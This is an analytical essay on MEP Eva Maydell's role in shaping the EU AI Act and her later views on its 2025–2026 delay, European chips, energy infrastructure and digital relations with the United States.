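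In July, Maydell defended Parliament's text on foundation models in EuroTech's *Interview with Eva Maydell MEP* (2023). She said that lawmakers should rely on general principles such as data checks, risk assessments and transparency, rather than play "whack-a-mole" by regulating each "next big thing". She thought the text struck that balance. Its duties were general, though Parliament had written them in response to one very prominent new product. She did not mention Article 28a or explain why she had changed her position, but the technology had advanced a great deal since she wrote that article, which may explain the change.

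In the same interview she called the pause letter "too alarmist for my personal views". She thought a pause was unrealistic, asking how it would be enforced and by whom, and preferred measures to reduce risk while development continued. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly, but it did not explain how. She agreed with its call for more reflection and discussion.

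The negotiations with the Council almost broke down over foundation models. In late November, Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported no progress on the subject. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules, which was closer to Maydell's position in 2022 than to Parliament's in 2023. When the negotiators settled on binding rules in December, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE complained in *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) that they had abandoned an approach based on how AI is used rather than on the technology. Maydell had written in 2022 that high risks are "better regulated by the application than the technology".

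### What the final law says

The table compares the main points in her draft with ITRE's opinion and the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Subject | Maydell's draft | ITRE's opinion | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | OECD wording of 2019 | Similar, with "content" | Close to OECD wording of 2023, with "content" |
| Training data | Best efforts on every criterion | Best possible efforts | Relevant and sufficiently representative; as free of errors and complete as possible |
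| Overseers' understanding | Sufficient | Commission's text | Proper |
| Measuring accuracy | European authority | Non-binding guidance | Commission encourages benchmarks |
| Access to source code | Last resort | Commission's text | Last resort |
| Maximum fine, data rules | €20 million or 4% | Commission's text | €15 million or 3% |
| Job advertising | Not high-risk | Commission's text | High-risk if targeted |
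| Task allocation | Not high-risk | Commission's text | High-risk if based on behaviour or personal traits |
| Deepfake notices | Clear and explicit | Commission's text | Clear and distinguishable |
| High-risk database | Replaced | Kept and extended | Kept |
| General-purpose AI | Outside the Act until given a purpose | No proposal | Duties for providers of models |

Maydell had asked lawmakers to take account of any change to the OECD's definition during the negotiations. The OECD revised it in November 2023, and the Act follows the revision closely. SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the new definition also distinguishes AI from simpler software, which had been one of her aims.

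Her influence is easiest to see in Article 15, over which ITRE probably had exclusive powers. The Act uses her phrase in requiring high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Its paragraph on benchmarks begins almost exactly like ITRE's. The Act also contains ITRE's longer, compulsory list of protections against attacks, which Maydell had wanted to make optional. Her draft amendments on source code and the competence of overseers also resemble the Act, but ITRE had dropped both.

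The Act keeps CV-sorting software in the high-risk category (JURIST, *EU Parliament passes first-ever AI regulatory act*, 2024). But it exempts systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. This exemption is close to amendment 117 and draws the distinction between uses that Maydell argued for in 2022. The provider decides whether a system qualifies, whereas amendment 33 would have settled doubtful cases in favour of regulation. A tool that only converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but the start-up's ranking tool would not, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

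The Act leaves out the first paragraph of Article 28a and keeps much of the second. Bird & Bird's *Political agreement on the AI Act* lists the duties for general-purpose AI: technical documentation, compliance with copyright law and a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. But anyone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The start-up therefore keeps its duties for the hiring tool, but the large firm must now tell the start-up enough about the model's capabilities and limits to let it comply.

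Maydell told EuroTech that ITRE was "the first to adopt" the language exempting research. ITRE did vote before the Council and the full Parliament adopted their positions, but Slovenia's 2021 text already contained a research exemption, and Maydell's amendment 24 uses almost the same sentence. Her version exempted research and development that does not lead to a system going on the market or into service. ITRE limited this to research, required respect for fundamental rights, and added an exemption for systems that exist solely for scientific research. The final Act exempts those systems, as well as research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A university team can therefore build and study a hiring tool in its laboratory without following the Act, but the exemption does not cover testing the tool in real-world conditions.

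## Implementation, delay and European technology, 2024 to 2026

Maydell had warned in 2022 that the AI Act would depend on how well the EU carried it out. By late 2025 she thought preparations were going slowly, and she explained why in *Bulgaria Has Everything to Start Creating AI models for Businesses*, an interview with the Bulgarian news agency BTA. The interview is undated, but it probably appeared on 26 or 27 November 2025, a week after the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. BTA numbers its articles in order, and this one falls between *People Fill Central Sofia during Protest against 2026 State Budget Bill* (2025), about a protest on 26 November, and *Southeast European Countries Retreating from Democratic Governance* (2025), about a lecture the next day.

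### What Maydell told BTA

Maydell said the biggest challenge was whether firms wanting to develop high-risk AI were ready to comply. "Every day, companies signal that they want a delay," she said. She put much of the blame on the Commission, which "did not provide sufficient and timely guidance". As a result, people increasingly believed that the EU had written the law to stop AI development, although lawmakers had wanted to help it by creating trust.

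National governments were also behind. The AI Act gave them until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise the law. By Maydell's count, only two or three of the 27 had passed the necessary legislation and another five had draft bills. Bulgaria had submitted a proposal.

She expected all this to lead to a partial postponement, though she may have been speaking after the Commission proposed one on 19 November. She told BTA that firms wanted a delay and why one was likely, but she did not call for one herself.

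Her complaint about guidance soon gained support when the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline to explain how a firm can tell whether its system is high-risk, as IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reported. The high-risk duties were then due to start in six months, and a firm that doesn't know whether its product is high-risk can't decide whether to pay for a conformity assessment. The technical standards were late too, but European standards bodies write those at the Commission's request, so the Commission was not responsible for every delay.

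Maydell also tried to reassure Bulgarian businesses. She said lower-risk AI had much lighter requirements, so any company could use AI to make its processes or production more efficient without facing "very strict regulations". This is true of some uses, such as software that predicts when a machine will break down, but a company that builds a tool to rank its own job applicants has a high-risk system.

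She had simplified in a similar way at a 2024 event covered in BTA's *EU Institutions Want to Develop AI*. She compared the AI Act to a pyramid, with more scrutiny for riskier uses, and said that "this part of the law" did not apply to the Bulgarian language model BgGPT because it was not as big as ChatGPT. Size matters for the extra duties on the most powerful models, but a firm that uses a small model to rank applicants still has to meet the high-risk requirements. At the same event, Dobromir Ivanov, head of an association of Bulgarian entrepreneurs, was more worried about his own government, which in his experience applies EU rules as restrictively as it can.

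### From a firm timetable to a delay

For much of 2025 the Commission resisted calls to pause the AI Act, though not consistently. On 6 June Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said it "should not rule out postponing some parts" of the Act if standards and guidelines were late, according to CADE's *EU tech chief Virkkunen opens door to AI act implementation delays*. Poland and several other member states were also interested in a delay. The Commission nevertheless decided to keep to the timetable, as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported.

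According to BTA, the German software company SAP and the French AI developer Mistral AI asked the EU to halt implementation of the law, arguing that it endangered Europe's ambitions in AI. In September Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. The Commission still refused a general moratorium.

Two months later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed the AI omnibus. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission attributed the delay to slow implementation by member states and companies' need for more time. Maydell gave BTA much the same reasons, but she also named the Commission as a cause.

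Under the Commission's proposed delay, the high-risk duties would begin six months after the Commission decided that the standards and guidelines were ready, according to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*. The latest start date would be 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, but firms could not have known how much earlier the duties might begin. Bertuzzi's (2025) *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties* reports that member states complained that the plan lacked clear criteria and predictability and did not involve national authorities enough. Some also asked what would happen if the omnibus did not pass before August 2026, when the original duties would begin.

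Parliament preferred fixed dates, and these remained after the negotiations. The table shows the main changes described in *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote.

| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
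| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudifier" systems and AI that generates child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The nudifier ban covers AI that produces sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, unless the provider has built in adequate safeguards. The Commission had not proposed a ban, but Parliament and the Council both added one in their negotiating positions. The ban makes the omnibus stricter than the original AI Act on this point.

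### The votes, and what is known of Maydell's position

The two rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, for IMCO, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, for LIBE. Their committees backed a joint position in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). The full Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

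Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The final text received 146 fewer votes in favour than Parliament's opening position, mostly because more members abstained. The Council adopted the law on 29 June (Council of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2026).

Maydell had no formal part in drafting Parliament's position. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), which members adopted in June, lists opinions from the transport, culture and legal affairs committees, but none from ITRE. Kokalari, who belongs to the same group as Maydell, told the chamber that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", but she was speaking as rapporteur, and her statement does not establish Maydell's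 view.

In her own statements, Maydell supports simpler rules in general. Shortly before the 2024 European elections, she told the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Christian Democrats, that the EU should cut red tape and "pursue de-regulation in targeted areas" (*AI could be a game changer for strengthening Europe's security*). She also said that lawmakers had deliberately left room to amend the AI Act "in a targeted way", but the reason she gave was that the rules on systemic risk might need to be clearer, not that firms might need relief.

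On 13 November 2025, six days before the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, Maydell voted to ease the EU's rules on corporate sustainability reporting. In a written explanation published by the European Parliament, she said the changes would simplify the rules and concentrate some requirements on larger companies. The vote fits her longstanding concern for smaller firms.

### Arguments over the delay

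The best argument for postponement was that the high-risk duties would have started before firms had the means to meet them. Without the official standards and the presumption of compliance they bring, a provider has to interpret phrases such as "sufficiently representative" data for itself and risks a fine if the regulator disagrees. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called the delay "urgent" for this reason. It also asked the EU to pass the delay separately from the more difficult changes, so that lawmakers would not rush those changes to meet the August deadline.

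Delay has a lasting drawback, however, because the AI Act is not retroactive. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that some of the most sensitive systems could stay outside the rules permanently. If the start-up with the applicant-ranking tool begins selling it to private employers in autumn 2027, it will not have to meet the high-risk requirements first, as it would have under the original timetable. The requirements will apply later only if it significantly changes the tool's design. Many developers change their software often enough to trigger them, but the rule also gives developers a reason to put off major improvements. Until the requirements apply, EU laws on discrimination and data protection still protect the applicants, but the AI Act does not require the start-up to check its training data for bias.

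Euronews quotes another critic, who warned that the Commission's proposals could let a biased AI model deny someone a loan without their knowledge. The Big Tech lobby group CCIA welcomed the delay but wanted the Commission to go further, for instance by raising the computing power threshold at which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. This would have left fewer models with the strictest duties.

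Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, argued in June 2025 that enforcing the AI Act would encourage companies to use AI, because they could be confident that products on the market were safe and worked. Dataconomy's *Why the EU's landmark AI Act might not go as planned* (2025) reports that she cited an estimate that only 13% of European companies used AI properly. Maydell had cited the same percentage a month earlier to argue for more investment in adoption. The two agree that the law should build trust. Van Sparrentak and supporters of a delay disagree about whether businesses lose more trust from waiting for the rules or from having to follow rules that nobody has explained. The 13% figure cannot settle this, since companies may avoid AI because it costs too much, they lack the skills or they see no use for it.

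Reopening the law also carried a political risk because, as the European Parliamentary Research Service noted, it could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations. McNamara presented the result as extending the timetable while preserving the law's structure, and most of it fits that description.

The omnibus goes further for machinery, which has to meet only the sector's own rules, and these must offer equivalent protection. Previously, the maker of a factory robot with an AI vision system, for example, faced both the machinery safety rules and the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE said that makers of machinery, medical technology and industrial software were already struggling with overlapping conformity requirements, and that the EU should simplify its data and cybersecurity laws too. In March MEPs had also wanted lighter AI Act duties for other products, including medical devices,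 radio equipment and toys. The omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component", so a feature that only assists the user or improves performance no longer automatically makes a product high-risk if the feature's failure would not endanger anyone.

None of this shows whether the AI Act or the overlap with other laws costs firms more. Firms were already paying to comply with the older laws, but the AI Act's high-risk duties had not started, so nobody could measure their cost in practice. By early 2026, those duties had mostly caused uncertainty and preparation costs.

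### Capital, chips and industrial adoption

Maydell thinks Europe needs more than better rules to develop a strong technology sector. In early 2025, in BTA's *Bulgaria Can Benefit from EU Competitiveness Compass If It Develops Strategic Sectors*, she said that the technology industry "cannot be built with regulations" and "grows organically from the ecosystem". She said the institutions' job was to remove obstacles and support the single market.

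Maydell accepted the proposals in the Competitiveness Compass, the economic growth plan that the Commission had presented on 29 January, "but not unconditionally", because she found many of its goals too general. The Commission named a lack of innovation as Europe's main problem, but also blamed electricity prices and the low productivity of traditional industry. Maydell thought cheaper power and less bureaucracy were essential, but she also thought Europe would still have to develop its technology industry afterwards. She cited Draghi's report on competitiveness, which she said gave that industry's weakness as the main reason for Europe's low growth.

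She was more specific in a plenary debate on 7 May 2025, according to a transcript published by the small German party Partei des Fortschritts. She asked the Commission to assess where Europe could lead in each sector, where it depended on others and where it should cooperate, and then to concentrate its money. She said that "instead of chasing the next Nvidia chip", Europe should back its strengths, such as quantum sensors and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips.

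Maydell knew the semiconductor sector from her work in 2023 as Parliament's rapporteur for the Chips Joint Undertaking, the public-private partnership that funds semiconductor research and pilot production lines under the EU's Chips Act. In 2025 she advised against abandoning semiconductors, since ASML is part of that industry, but also against competing where an American company was already far ahead.

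To pay for this, Maydell proposed that the European Innovation Council, which funds young technology companies, draw on pension and insurance funds. She also wanted the Commission to lead in setting up a public-private investment fund within the current EU budget. She said savers could earn higher long-term returns, but did not mention that investments in untested technology also fail more often. A fund that puts public money into a few priority areas does much more than remove obstacles. If private investors choose the companies, the fund can be reconciled with her view that the industry grows organically, but in her speech she said only that it could build on private market standards.

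Her last proposal was to get traditional industries to use AI. She said Europe might rely on others for semiconductors and components, but its strength lay in applying technology, and it was "not the inventors but the adopters who lead industrial revolutions". She gave no example, and Britain, which led the first industrial revolution, was both an inventor and an adopter. Still, the argument suits an economy with many manufacturers and few large AI companies. A car-parts factory can use AI to find defects even if no European company trained the model. But a factory that uses a foreign model depends on the supplier's prices and terms, so faster adoption can deepen the dependence that Maydell wanted the Commission to assess.

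### Electricity, permits and the regions

By 2026 Maydell was putting more emphasis on the physical infrastructure behind AI. In an exchange with the EPP group in the Committee of the Regions, the EU's assembly of local and regional politicians, she said that AI was putting unprecedented pressure on energy systems. The group's account quotes her as saying that neither Brussels alone nor "more legislation for its own sake" could make Europe competitive. She called for faster permits, stronger grids, affordable energy and a central role for cohesion policy, the EU's funding for poorer regions. She also wanted the EU to plan digital and energy infrastructure together, arguing that AI, chip production and cloud computing could not otherwise grow in Europe.

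Olgierd Geblewicz, president of the Polish region of West Pomerania, gave his region as an example of the problem. Its green energy production equals around 130% of its total energy consumption, but limited grid capacity threatens to hold back new energy projects and data centres. He proposed a European study to identify regions with enough renewable energy to host data centres.

The other speakers were also more specific than Maydell, who set priorities but did not say how to speed up permits or who would pay for the grids. Carlos Moedas, the mayor of Lisbon, suggested that the EU consider tacit approval, under which a project can go ahead if the authorities miss a deadline to respond. Frank Proust, a councillor from Nîmes, said that Europe's ambitions had far outgrown its budgets. National and local authorities issue most permits, so faster permitting would depend largely on them. This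 supports Maydell's point about Brussels but also limits what she can achieve as an MEP.

### Sovereignty and the United States

Maydell wants Europe to depend less on others without cutting itself off. In a debate on EU digital rules on 8 October 2025, she cited another leader's remark that strategic autonomy "is not isolation" and added that it was not war either. She said Europe should know its strengths and weaknesses and build "partnerships where we can, and resilience where we must". A month later she voted for a resolution on a digital trade agreement with Singapore. She explained that the agreement would set predictable rules for digital trade and that the resolution stressed the EU's right to keep making its own rules.

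The October debate concerned two laws that had angered the US government: the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. Maydell said the EU was not using fines under these laws to expand its budget, "nor are they tariffs". Their purpose was to set standards for safety and protect rights. A fine does differ from a tariff, because a company pays it only if it breaks the law, but this does not fully answer the American complaint, since most of the companies the DMA covers are American. Maydell seemed to recognise that the legal argument would not be enough. Later in the debate, she said that Europe needed to explain its laws more clearly and that its disputes with American companies would spread well beyond technology.

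She has criticised Washington but still treats it as an ally. In November 2024, a week after Donald Trump's election, she said that if he took a transactional approach, Europe should practise "spreadsheet diplomacy" and look for common ground. In May 2025, during the dispute over US tariffs, she pointed to a record $976 billion in goods trade the year before and warned that economic nationalism "does not make you first, but it makes you alone". She said Europe could respond with resolve, but that its priority was "principled openness".

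Maydell wanted the EU to be tougher on social media's role in elections. In December 2024 MEPs debated TikTok's role in Romania's presidential election, in which Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate, had unexpectedly won the first round. Maydell blamed Russian interference and said that fines were not enough, because they punish a platform only after the damage is done. She wanted DSA enforcers to work in "war rooms" with intelligence services, ministries and prosecutors, and she urged the EU to change the law if existing rules could not stop such interference.
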